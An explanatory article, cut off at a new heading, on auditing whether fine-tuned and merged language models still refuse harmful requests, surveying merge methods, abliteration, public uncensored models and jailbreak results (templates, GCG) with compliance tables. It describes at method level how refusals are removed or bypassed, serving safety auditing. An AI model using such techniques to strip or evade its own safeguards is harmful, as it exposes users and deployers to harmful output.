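# Auditing refusal in fine-tuned and merged language models without labelled data

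## What is a refusal audit, and what does "without labelled data" mean?

A refusal audit checks whether a language model still declines harmful requests after someone has changed it. Developers train chat models to refuse requests such as those for working malware or help with fraud. The resulting behaviour is stored in the same billions of numerical weights as the model's other abilities, and anyone with a copy of the weights can alter it.

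A company wants an assistant for its accountants. On a site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face, an employee finds one that a hobbyist made by combining a general chat model, a maths specialist and a role-play model. The hobbyist's description gives arithmetic scores but doesn't mention safety. The company can run the model and read its replies, but nobody has labelled which replies are refusals and which give harmful help. Before its staff use the model, the company wants to know whether it still refuses what the original chat model refused.

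This situation is common. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, put the number of such merged models on public hubs in the tens of thousands. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 downloadable fine-tunes of a single model, Llama-2 7B, in July 2025. Some makers remove refusals on purpose. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, cites a survey that found 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models on Hugging Face. Other makers, like the hobbyist here, only want a model that is better at maths.

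### From refusal training to merged weights

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word on an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. A second round of training, on example conversations and on comparisons between better and worse answers, turns it into an assistant. Part of that round pairs harmful requests with refusals, which makes the opening words of a refusal likely after a harmful request. Those openings can be very uniform. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which studies a small Llama chat model, about 88 percent of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts begin with "I can't".

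Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains far fewer numbers. It freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W₀, so that an input x gives W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 8 (B has eight columns, A has eight rows) adjusts 65,536. With GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file a fine-tuner has to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The fine-tuner can publish that small file, called the adapter, by itself, or can compute W₀ + BA once and publish the result, which has the same size and format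 as any other full model.

In both cases the change is a difference between two sets of weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this difference a task vector: the weights of the fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it came from, entry by entry. Add the vector back with a multiplier of 1 and the fine-tuned model returns. They also showed that one can add the vectors of several fine-tunes to the same starting model and obtain most of the skills at once, with no further training. The product of such arithmetic is a merge, and Ma and colleagues write the general recipe as

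θ(merged) = θ(base) + Σᵢ λᵢ · f(τᵢ)

The merged weights equal the weights of the shared starting model, θ(base), plus a weighted sum of the ingredients' processed task vectors. Here τᵢ is the task vector of ingredient i, f is the processing the chosen method applies to it, and the merge coefficient λᵢ is the number that multiplies the result.

Four methods account for much of the literature. Averaging, which *Model soups* (2022) applied to several fine-tuned versions of one model, takes the mean of the weights. In the formula, f leaves each vector unchanged and every coefficient is one divided by the number of models. Task arithmetic also leaves the vectors unchanged, but the person merging the models chooses the coefficients. TIES sets the small entries of each vector to zero, determines for each weight whether the positive or negative entries have the larger total magnitude, and combines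 only the entries with that sign. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which sets a random share p of each vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p) to keep a layer's output the same on average. The person merging the models then combines the resulting vectors using one of the other methods.

A model with two weights is enough to show how the merging methods differ. Suppose the base has weights (1.0, 1.0) and refuses a harmful request whenever its second weight is above 0.4. A maths fine-tune has moved to (1.4, 0.8) and a role-play fine-tune to (0.9, 0.2), so the task vectors are (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.1, −0.8). The role-play model no longer refuses. Task arithmetic with both coefficients at 1 gives 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 for the first weight and 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.0 for the second. For TIES, suppose trimming keeps only the entry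 with the larger magnitude in each vector, 0.4 from the first and −0.8 from the second, which removes the sign conflict in the first weight. For DARE, let p be one half.

| Model | Coefficients | First weight | Second weight | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| Maths fine-tune | – | 1.4 | 0.8 | yes |
| Role-play fine-tune | – | 0.9 | 0.2 | no |
| Averaging | 0.5 each | 1.15 | 0.5 | yes |
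| Task arithmetic | 1 each | 1.3 | 0.0 | no |
| TIES | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | no |
| DARE, if both first entries survive | 0.5 each | 1.3 | 1.0 | yes |
| DARE, if both second entries survive | 0.5 each | 1.0 | 0.0 | no |

In the toy example, the same two ingredients give a model that refuses or one that does not, depending on the recipe. The example exaggerates the effect of the method, because in a real model no single weight decides a refusal and DARE's random choices even out over billions of entries. When Ma and colleagues built 120 merges, the harmful compliance rates (the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils) under four methods stayed within 0.035 of one another. The ingredient and the base mattered, as did the coefficient for an ingredient without refusals.

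Merging needs models that started from the same weights. Song and Zheng (2026) call this the most important condition in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. They explain that such models stay close together, and that under standard assumptions the loss (the training error) of the average of two models exceeds the mean of their losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between them. People who merge models usually care about the loss on maths or code, but a low loss on those tasks doesn't show when the merged model will refuse.

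The word "base" is also confusing because some writers use it for a model that has had only next-word training, with no refusal training. In the formula, it means whichever model the person merging subtracted. If they subtracted that kind of model, each ingredient's task vector includes the changes from refusal training and all other later training, so a coefficient of 0.5 halves the refusal changes too.

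### Who can see what

The *base developer* holds the training data and knows what the refusal training covered, but cannot see what others do with the weights once they are public. The *fine-tuner* has the base weights and their own dataset, which often stays private. Zhong and Raghunathan treat this as normal for open models and design their method around it.

The *merger* may have seen neither dataset. Merging requires a few weight files and a list of coefficients, and Yu and colleagues did it entirely on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that training needs. A merger can choose ingredients and coefficients by testing them on examples of the desired skill. For example, Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face and kept the task vectors that most improved a text classifier on held-out examples. Such a search does not measure refusals, so a loss of them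 would go undetected. Ma and colleagues therefore assume a well-meaning merger who wants a skill and may pick up an ingredient that erodes safety, with no warning that it does so. Messenger also considers an attacker who substitutes altered weights under a trusted name.

The *hub* receives every upload, but its scanners search model files for malicious code and don't test how the model behaves. Even their search for malicious code is uneven. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), one scanner on Hugging Face returns "No issue" for a file format that it does not support. That label therefore doesn't show how the model behaves, or even that the file was checked for malicious code.

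The last role is the *deployer*, the company in the example. It has the merged weights and can run them, so it can read both the model's replies and its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between prompt and reply. If the description on the hub names a base model, the company can also download that and subtract its weights from the merged ones. It has to rely on the uploader's claim about which base was used, though, and it may have no list of ingredients or coefficients. One person can fill two of these roles, and many people who merge models also fine-tune them.

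### Three kinds of label

Some audits are described as needing no labelled data. Their requirements can differ widely, because an audit can use labels on three different things.

Labels on *prompts* mark a request as harmful or harmless. Messenger uses them in matched pairs. For example, one prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home, and its partner asks how to build a birdhouse at home. A set of these pairs is called a contrast set. Prompt labels take little work because they do not depend on the model, so the same list can be used for every audit.

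Labels on *replies* record what a given model did with a request. They depend on the model, so each new merge needs new ones, and somebody has to read the replies. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people read a sample of 185 replies from 6,830 and agreed on whether the reply was a refusal in 183 cases. The usual substitute for human readers is a judge, which is a program or a second model that labels the replies but makes errors of its own.

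Labels on *models* mark a whole model as safe or unsafe, or as original or tampered with. Few such labels exist, and people often take them from the model's name, which can be misleading. In Messenger's test, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which circulates as a standard instruction-tuned model, complied with 95 percent of the harmful requests.

Whether a prompt is harmful and whether the model refuses it are separate labels. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) scores each detector against both the prompt's harm label and what the model actually did. The distinction matters for DarkIdol, a model that its maker fine-tuned to drop its refusals. Messenger found that its activations still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones cleanly, by 5.45 standard deviations, but that it complies with 97 percent of the harmful ones.

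With the three kinds in hand, one can see what the audits leave out and what they keep.

| Audit | Labels on prompts | Labels on replies | Labels on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation scanner (Messenger) | 16 pairs for each of three concepts | none for a scan | 14 models of known status, to set and test the thresholds |
| Overlap screen for task vectors (Ma and colleagues) | none | none | one copy of the base known to have lost its refusals |
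| WeightWatch, a weight-difference monitor (Zhong and Raghunathan) | none | none | the base, which the method takes as the point of comparison |
| Replies scored by judges (Ma and colleagues) | 400 harmful requests | 100 by hand, to check the judges | none |

Most of these audits don't use labelled replies, but they usually need something else in their place. Messenger says his scanner needs "no labeled training data beyond paired contrastive prompts", and he set its thresholds by looking at models whose history he knew. Ma and colleagues' overlap screen is called "data-free" and runs without prompts, but it compares a task vector with the difference between the base model and an abliterated copy. Abliteration is an edit that removes the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that most clearly separates prompts it refuses from prompts it answers. The screen therefore depends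 on someone having made that copy and knowing that it no longer refuses.

WeightWatch comes closest to using no labels, but it still needs data and a reference model. In their tests, Zhong and Raghunathan ran ordinary chat conversations through the model to learn what normal activity looks like. The method also compares the suspect model with its base, which serves as the trusted reference model. For a deployer, it is therefore most useful to read "without labelled data" narrowly, as meaning that nobody has labelled the replies of the model under audit. Whether the other two kinds of label exist and fit this merge is a separate question.

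### Refusing is not the same as being harmless

Replies are hard to label because a reply can both refuse and do harm, or do neither. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses a rubric with four types of refusal, including selective refusal, which declines part of a request, and five types of compliance, including answers with a disclaimer and wrong answers. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) points out that a reply to a toxic prompt may offer a safe alternative without refusing, and that a reply a detector counts as a refusal may still contain unsafe material.

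Under a strict definition, a refusal declines the request and does not supply the harmful content. A reply that apologises and then gives the instructions is therefore harmful compliance. A reply that offers a safe alternative without declining is neither a refusal nor harmful compliance, so an auditor can't calculate the harmful compliance rate by subtracting the refusal rate from 100 percent. Many papers call the harmful compliance rate the "attack success rate", even when the prompts were plain requests. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, human readers marked refusal and unsafe content separately, which is safer than inferring one from the other.

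### A flag, an estimate and a certificate

Audits also differ in what they give the deployer. The least informative result is a warning flag. Messenger's scanner takes under a minute and returns PASS, WARNING or CRITICAL, depending on how far apart the model's activations are for harmful and harmless prompts. A deployer with fifty models can use these flags to decide which to examine first. But a flag doesn't measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, and PASS does not mean that such compliance is rare, as DarkIdol shows. Its separation is well above the PASS threshold of 3.5 standard deviations.

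An estimate gives a number for the harmful compliance rate, and that number depends on the requests and the scoring method. Messenger got his 95 percent for the Mistral model above from 20 requests, using a program that looked for refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each reply. Ma and colleagues sent the same model 400 requests from another collection, counted a reply only when two judges both called it unsafe, and got 48 percent. Both figures may be right for the requests and scoring used. An estimate does not need human labels for every reply. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, combines a small set of replies that people have labelled with a much larger set that only a judge has scored.

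A certificate goes further than an estimate by stating that the harmful compliance rate on a given set of requests is below a limit, say 5 percent, with a stated chance of error. If that chance is 5 percent, a model whose true rate is at or above the limit would obtain the certificate at most one time in twenty. Suppose a model fulfils 3 of 100 randomly chosen harmful requests and the scoring is perfect. The estimate is 3 percent, but a model with a true rate of exactly 5 percent would fulfil 3 or fewer about 26 percent of the time, so the deployer can't issue the certificate yet. If the model fulfils 12 of 400, the estimate is still 3 percent, but the corresponding chance is 3.6 percent, so the deployer can issue it. If the judge is imperfect, the deployer also has to allow for its errors, which the test in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does by measuring them on a small labelled set.

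Even a sound certificate of this kind is easy to obtain for a model that refuses everything or that produces only nonsense after a bad merge. Ma and colleagues therefore report a capability score next to every safety score. Harmless prompts give a more direct check. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), which studies edits to individual neurons, tests every edited model on 500 risky prompts and 500 matched harmless ones. The best edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its refusal rate on requests about hate and crime to between 82 and 95 percent, while it refused at most 8 percent of the matched harmless prompts. If only the risky prompts had counted, an edit that made the model refuse every request would have scored higher.

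A low refusal rate on harmless prompts does not make a model useful either. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* compares two ways of labelling a model's training data. One lowered refusals of harmless prompts by about 5 percentage points, but 71 percent of the replies to those prompts hit the length limit, compared with 66 percent under the other. An answer that is cut off before the total may be no more useful to the accountants than a refusal.

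## How much do fine-tuning and merging change refusal?

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a chat model can lose some of its refusals through further training on harmless data. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) showed that including one unsafe model in a merge can make the merged model unsafe. Researchers now treat both results as background, but a deployer cannot tell from them how much refusal a particular model has lost. Measurements from 2026 range from no loss to compliance with most harmful requests.

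### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) fine-tuned the small chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. They trained with five random seeds and used a language model to judge the replies. The original model refused 95.5 percent of harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned models refused 81.0 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between seeds. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 58.2 to 68.4 percent.

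The model also refused fewer harmless prompts after the training, down from 19.8 percent to 7.3 percent. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts therefore barely changed, from 75.7 percentage points to 73.7. Most of the drop in refusals of harmful prompts looks like a general shift away from refusing, and only a little of it looks like a weaker ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The accountants in the earlier example would notice fewer needless refusals and better arithmetic, and would probably consider the new model an improvement.

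The loss of refusal also depended on how much weight training gave to the final answer. The answer takes up about 5 percent of the text in a GSM8K solution, and ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally. When Heimann and Jacob gave the answer as much total weight as the reasoning before it, the model kept a refusal rate of 85.7 percent at nearly the same accuracy, and refusal was higher than under ordinary fine-tuning in all five seeds. An even heavier weight on the answer kept refusal at 89.2 percent but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Two people can therefore tune the same model on the same data to nearly the same accuracy and get different refusal rates.

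The choice of data and model made a larger difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8 percent of harmful prompts after the GSM8K training, but only 49.6 percent after the same procedure with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Both datasets count as harmless, so a deployer can't infer much about refusal just from knowing that the fine-tuning data was harmless.

Researchers made those fine-tunes for an experiment. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead compared public fine-tunes from Hugging Face with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmful compliance rate over five benchmarks, where a majority of three judges decides whether a response complies. A separate score measures how often a model accepts harmless prompts. The changes follow little pattern, as seven of the twelve models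 they tested at the 1–2 billion parameter scale show.

| Public fine-tune | Family | Change in safety score | Change in acceptance of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama-3.2-1B | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| code-instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Abliterated | Llama-3.2-1B | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen3-1.7B | −13.5 | −9.0 |
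| hh_harmful | Qwen3-1.7B | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen3-1.7B | +18.5 | −29.7 |

The abliterated Llama and the Qwen model with "harmful" in its name lost less than three points, while a coding model lost 13.5. Sushi-Coder complied with more harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the largest gain in safety, but it also refused far more harmless prompts, so much of that gain may come from a general increase in refusals.

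On average, the Llama fine-tunes lost 4.9 points of refusal and the Qwen fine-tunes gained 0.7. The Llama figure includes one model that had no instruction training; without it, the loss is about 3 points. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, so these averages don't describe the hub as a whole, but they make it hard to defend a single correction factor, such as assuming that fine-tuning lowers refusal by five points.

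### SkillSafe-Bench: one ingredient added to a chat model

The most systematic measurements for merges come from SkillSafe-Bench, the source of the 120 merges mentioned earlier, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They merged each with either a LoRA that they had trained on maths problems or a public abliterated model, which they call "uncensored". They used four merging methods (linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES) and five coefficients between 0.2 and 1.0.

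Every merge then answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection that covers topics including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright violations. Each merge received each request once, in fixed wording. As before, a reply counted as harmful compliance only if both judge models flagged it. The capability test was GSM8K.

The harmful compliance rates for task arithmetic, in percent, were as follows.

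| Base (rate before merging) | Ingredient | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (19.5) | maths | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen (19.5) | uncensored | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama (17.0) | maths | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama (17.0) | uncensored | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral (48.3) | maths | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
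| Mistral (48.3) | uncensored | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

Merging in an uncensored model raised harmful compliance on all three base models, and larger merge coefficients raised it further. At a coefficient of 0.2, the effect can be too small to notice. On Llama, the rate rose from 17.0 to 18.2 percent, a difference of five requests out of 400. The increase did not show up in the arithmetic score either. At a coefficient of 0.6, the uncensored Qwen merge solved 80 percent of the GSM8K problems, the same share as the unmerged model, but its harmful compliance rate had more than doubled.

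Harmful compliance fell at every coefficient in the maths merges of Qwen and Llama, but Ma and colleagues concluded that the fall is largely an artefact of scoring. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and its official check for these compares the reply with the original to see whether the model copied it. Ma and colleagues had used their two general-purpose judges instead. On the smaller set of 50 requests that they used for attacks, 13 of which concern copyright, the judges flagged 21 percent of the copyright replies from the Qwen base and its maths merges, while the official check flagged none. Some of the unmerged models' apparent harmful compliance was therefore not harmful, and the maths merges mainly reduced that part. The safest reading is that the maths ingredient did not weaken refusal in these two models.

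On Mistral, merging in maths models raised compliance to 65 percent, as high as merging in uncensored ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weak refusals, which they say almost any change can remove, whereas a model with firm refusals tolerates a harmless ingredient. Their explanation fits the three bases, but only one of those is weak, and it fits a fourth base less well. Qwen2.5-14B complied with only 8 percent of the requests before merging, less than the 7B model, but the maths ingredient raised the rate to 14 percent, or about 24 more requests in 400. The rate hardly changed on two more bases, going from 12 to 14 percent on Phi-4-mini and staying at 2 percent on Gemma-2-9B. A low compliance rate before merging therefore gave some protection but did not rule out an increase.

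Ma and colleagues also merged other models and LoRAs into Qwen2.5-7B at a coefficient of 0.6. Harmful compliance rose from 20 percent in the base model to 24 percent with a coding LoRA and 28 percent with an Alpaca LoRA. The Alpaca increase agrees in direction with Heimann and Jacob's Alpaca result. Compliance reached 47 percent with a model that had its refusals removed by ordinary fine-tuning instead of abliteration, and 62 percent with another abliterated model.

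The names of public checkpoints again did not reliably indicate how often they refused. Of six Qwen checkpoints that their makers describe as uncensored or abliterated, five complied with between 42 and 68 percent of the requests when unmerged. The sixth complied with 21 percent, about the same as the original model.

The four merging methods gave similar results partly because of how SkillSafe-Bench is designed. Each merge adds a single task vector to the base, so TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve and does little more than drop small entries. Averaging and task arithmetic become nearly the same operation once the coefficient is fixed. SkillSafe-Bench therefore shows that the method matters little when someone adds one task vector to a chat model, but it does not test merges in which several task vectors conflict.

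### When the refusal comes from an ingredient

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged several models at once and found very large differences between merging methods. They trained five experts from the same Qwen 3.5 model, for maths, code, instruction following, other languages, and safety. They trained the safety expert on the BeaverTails safety dataset. They then merged all five and measured how often the merged model refused HarmBench requests.

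They mainly studied how long to train the experts. For each expert, they found the training step with the lowest error on held-out data and saved copies at eight points, from a quarter of that duration to five times it. People usually merge the copy with the lowest error. These are the refusal rates, in percent, for the two larger model sizes at the lowest-error step and at five times that duration:

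| Method | 2B, usual point | 2B, five times | 4B, usual point | 4B, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 12.5 | 3.0 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Greedy soup | 12.5 | 2.5 | 23.0 | 7.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 30.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| TIES | 36.0 | 23.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 |
| DARE and TIES | 37.5 | 45.5 | 53.5 | 61.5 |

For the 4B model, refusal never exceeded 25.5 percent with simple averaging at any training duration, while with TIES it reached 68.5 percent at three times the usual duration. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that TIES and DARE work best with overtrained experts. Their 2B results support this only for DARE. With TIES, refusal in the 2B model was highest at the usual duration and had fallen to 16.5 percent at three times that. At 0.8B, no method reached 25 percent at any duration.

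The arithmetic of merging explains much of the gap. Averaging five models multiplies each task vector by one fifth, so the merged weights keep only a fifth of the safety expert's changes. TIES can keep a large change by the safety expert without dividing it by five if the other four experts' changes to that weight are small enough to be trimmed. Task arithmetic also applied the safety expert more strongly than averaging, because Kozodoi and colleagues chose its best coefficient from 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Some of the difference between methods therefore comes from how strongly each one applies the safety expert, which Ma and colleagues held equal across methods.

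Greedy soup fails for another reason. It adds experts one at a time and keeps each one only if it improves the merged model's score on held-out tasks. Those scores measured accuracy, so improvements in safety did not count towards keeping the safety expert. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that the procedure may have dropped that expert when it hurt accuracy.

A damaged model that answers harmful requests with nonsense also has a low refusal rate. That matters for the lowest figures in the table, because at five times the usual duration, simple averaging also lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy on the other four skills. The paper's main results don't include a refusal rate for the unmerged Qwen 3.5, so readers can compare recipes but can't tell how much refusal each merge lost.

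In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) report results for the base model and for each fine-tuned copy before merging. They started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a chat model that refused only 28.7 percent of a set of adversarial harmful prompts. Fine-tuning one copy on about 262,000 examples to refuse such prompts raised refusal to 88.0 percent. They fine-tuned another copy on about 9,000 medical prompts to grade how harmful a prompt is on a four-level scale, and this copy chose the right level 77.0 percent of the time. They then merged the two copies with equal weight using four methods: linear averaging, TIES, DARE with TIES, and SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line.

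Models produced by all four merging methods still refused, at rates between 81.1 and 85.3 percent, but grading accuracy fell to at most 12.9 percent, and to 0.6 percent under TIES. The merged models also refused between 19 and 27 percent of harmless prompts, compared with about 7 percent for the original.

Choudhary and colleagues trace the result to the size of the task vectors. In every layer, the refusal vector was about four to five times as long as the grading vector. The two vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions (cosine similarity 0.011), so they were not simply cancelling each other out. But where their entries had opposite signs, TIES kept the larger one, which came from the refusal vector 73.5 percent of the time.

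To test this explanation, they trained the refusal model again on only 9,000 examples, which made its large weight changes much rarer. Alone, this model refused 77.0 percent of the prompts. After merging, the rate depended heavily on the method:

| Refusal rate (%) | Trained on 262,000 examples | Trained on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal model, unmerged | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Linear averaging | 81.1 | 58.8 |
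| SLERP | 81.2 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| DARE and TIES | 85.3 | 29.2 |

Linear averaging kept 88 percent of the refusal that training had added to the original 28.7 when the vector was large, and 62 percent when it was smaller. DARE with TIES was the best method with the large vector but the worst with the smaller one, where its merge refused about as often as a model without the extra refusal training. The same combination was among the best in Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments. Neither result shows that a particular method generally preserves refusal.

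Size does not fully explain the result. The retrained model was already worse at refusing before merging, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, and grading accuracy stayed at or below 10.5 percent for three of the four methods even with equal amounts of data. The grading score is also hard to interpret, because a model that refuses a medical prompt gives no grade and scores zero, whether or not it still represents the harm internally. The unmodified Gemma scored 0.3 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, probably because it seldom gave a grade. The experiment shows that the merged models stopped giving correct grades, but not that they lost the ability to recognise harm.

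These two studies differ from SkillSafe-Bench on whether the merging method matters because the refusal came from a different part of the merge. A merge adds task vectors, each scaled by a coefficient, to an unscaled base model. Ma and colleagues used a chat model as the base, so every merge included all of its refusal training, and refusal could fall only if the added task vector damaged it. In the other two studies, much or all of the refusal had to come from a task vector, so how much of it reached the merged model depended on the method, the coefficient and the vector's size relative to the others.

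The company with the hobbyist's merge therefore can't learn much from the method's name on the hub unless it also knows which model the hobbyist used as the base and whether that model already refused. If the base was a chat model, the risk comes from the other models in the merge. If the base had no refusal training, simple averaging would have cut the chat model's contribution to a third.

### Plain requests and attacks

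All the SkillSafe-Bench rates so far come from plain requests. Ma and colleagues also tested whether a merge that refuses plain requests withstands attacks, or jailbreaks, in which a user reworks a refused request until the model complies. They ran several kinds of attack, including a set of public jailbreak templates and an automated search called GCG, on 50 randomly chosen HarmBench requests. For this test they added three more bases and compared all six before and after merging with a maths ingredient at a coefficient of 0.6. The table gives harmful compliance in percent, with a dash where they report no rate.

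| Base | Plain requests | Templates | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 → 2 | 64 → 60 | 0 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 → 14 | 54 → 70 | 20 → 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 10 | 76 → 70 | 48 → 28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 → 14 | 16 → 14 | 28 → 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 → 8 | – → 22 to 24 | 22 → 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 → 65 | – | 50 → 54 |

(The Llama range under templates covers more than one coefficient.)

The clearest case is Gemma's maths merge, which complied with 2 percent of the plain requests, the lowest rate of the six merges, but 60 percent under the template attack. With only 50 requests, the 95 percent interval for the rate under attack runs from about 46 to 72 percent, still well above 2 percent. Phi-4-mini's merge complied with more of the plain requests than Gemma's, but with only 14 percent under the same attack. A deployer who ranked the six merges by their refusal of plain requests would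 have put Gemma's first, although it was one of the most vulnerable to the attack.

The unmerged Gemma model already complied with 64 percent of requests under the templates, so merging did not cause its weakness. The same is true of Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 76 percent before merging and 70 percent after. Ma and colleagues tested whether merging weakens a deeper resistance to attack while leaving plain refusals in place, and they found no sign of this for most of these bases. Qwen2.5-14B might be an exception, since its rate rose from 54 to 70 percent, but that is a difference of only eight requests.

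Attacks can hide the effect of a bad ingredient. Under the templates, Qwen2.5-7B with the uncensored ingredient complied with 72 percent of the requests, slightly fewer than the unmerged base model. The base already complied with most requests under attack, so the ingredient had little refusal left to remove. Phi-4-mini withstood the templates, and adding the uncensored ingredient raised its compliance under attack from 16 to 72 percent. Comparing a merge with its base under attack therefore shows damage only if the base resists that attack.

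A model's resistance to one attack is also a poor guide to its resistance to another. GCG's success rate was only 4 percent against the Gemma merge, and it was higher against Phi-4-mini than against either Qwen merge. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the small search budget they gave GCG, and they rank the six bases by the template results alone. That is reasonable, but it means that "robust" describes Phi-4-mini's behaviour only under one set of templates. For the unmerged Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate was 76 percent with templates, 48 percent with GCG and 20 percent with a multi-turn attack that used a small, weak model as the attacker. These figures are all lower bounds on what a more capable attacker could achieve.

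The gap in compliance between plain requests and GCG attacks is unlikely to be chance for the maths merges of Qwen2.5-7B. It averaged 17 points (95 percent interval 9 to 25) over the merging coefficients that Ma and colleagues tested, and 25 points without the copyright requests. On Llama the gap was about 3 points and could have been zero. On Mistral, which already complied with about half of the plain requests, GCG added about 1 point on average.

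How much this matters depends on who will use the model. Accountants in an office are unlikely to run jailbreak templates, so the rate on plain requests is more relevant for them. If the company puts the same merge behind a public chat window, some visitors will try jailbreak templates, and a low rate on plain requests is almost no help in predicting what they will get.

### Is a merge at least as safe as its public base?

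In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merge chat models with their base models, which were trained only to predict the next word, because the result is less overconfident and often more accurate. They acknowledge that merging could dilute refusals. But they argue that the base model, which has no safety training, is a "safety floor" because anyone can already download it, and that any merge between the two is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". If this argument holds, much of the measurement described in this section would be unnecessary.

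Their own measurements don't quite support this. They tested merges of Qwen2.5-7B on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language on which a higher score is safer. The model without safety training scored 60.3 and the chat model scored 82.8. All nine merges of the two scored lower than either, from 57.8 to 59.3. They fell at most 2.5 points below the model without safety training, and because the merges are similar and took the same test, one chance measurement error may explain all nine low scores. On a test of hazardous knowledge, all nine Gemma-3-12B merges showed slightly more knowledge than either parent.

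Averaging puts a merged model's weights between those of its parents, but its behaviour doesn't have to fall between theirs. Hu and colleagues' main finding is that merged models can be more accurate than both parents, and if accuracy can fall outside the parents' range, safety can too.

ToxiGen scores also fall quickly with merging. Gemma's chat model scored 86.4, and the model without safety training scored 43.2. A merge of nine parts chat model to one part of the other scored 58.2, so replacing a tenth of the chat model removed about two thirds of the gain. The merge still scored between 73.8 and 76.2 for following instructions, depending on the method, against 77.1 for the chat model. ToxiGen doesn't measure refusal, so refusal rates might fall more or less than these scores did. But the example undermines the idea of a safety floor in a second way. A model with only next-word training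 is poor at following instructions of any kind, and the unmerged Gemma scored 19.4 for this. A merge that refuses as rarely as that model but is nearly as capable as the chat model could give much more useful answers to a harmful request.

Hu and colleagues make the claim only for merges of a model with its own chat version. People often merge a public chat model with something else, and the claim is false for those merges. In SkillSafe-Bench, 80 of the 120 merges had a higher harmful compliance rate than the public chat model they started from. These were all 60 merges with the uncensored ingredient and all 20 that combined Mistral with the maths ingredient.

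The argument still holds only for the public at large. If a more dangerous model is already free to download, one more merge may add little to what a determined person can do. But the company's staff and customers will be using the merge, and how it responds to them doesn't depend on what else is on the hub.

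## Can a model's replies be scored without human labels?

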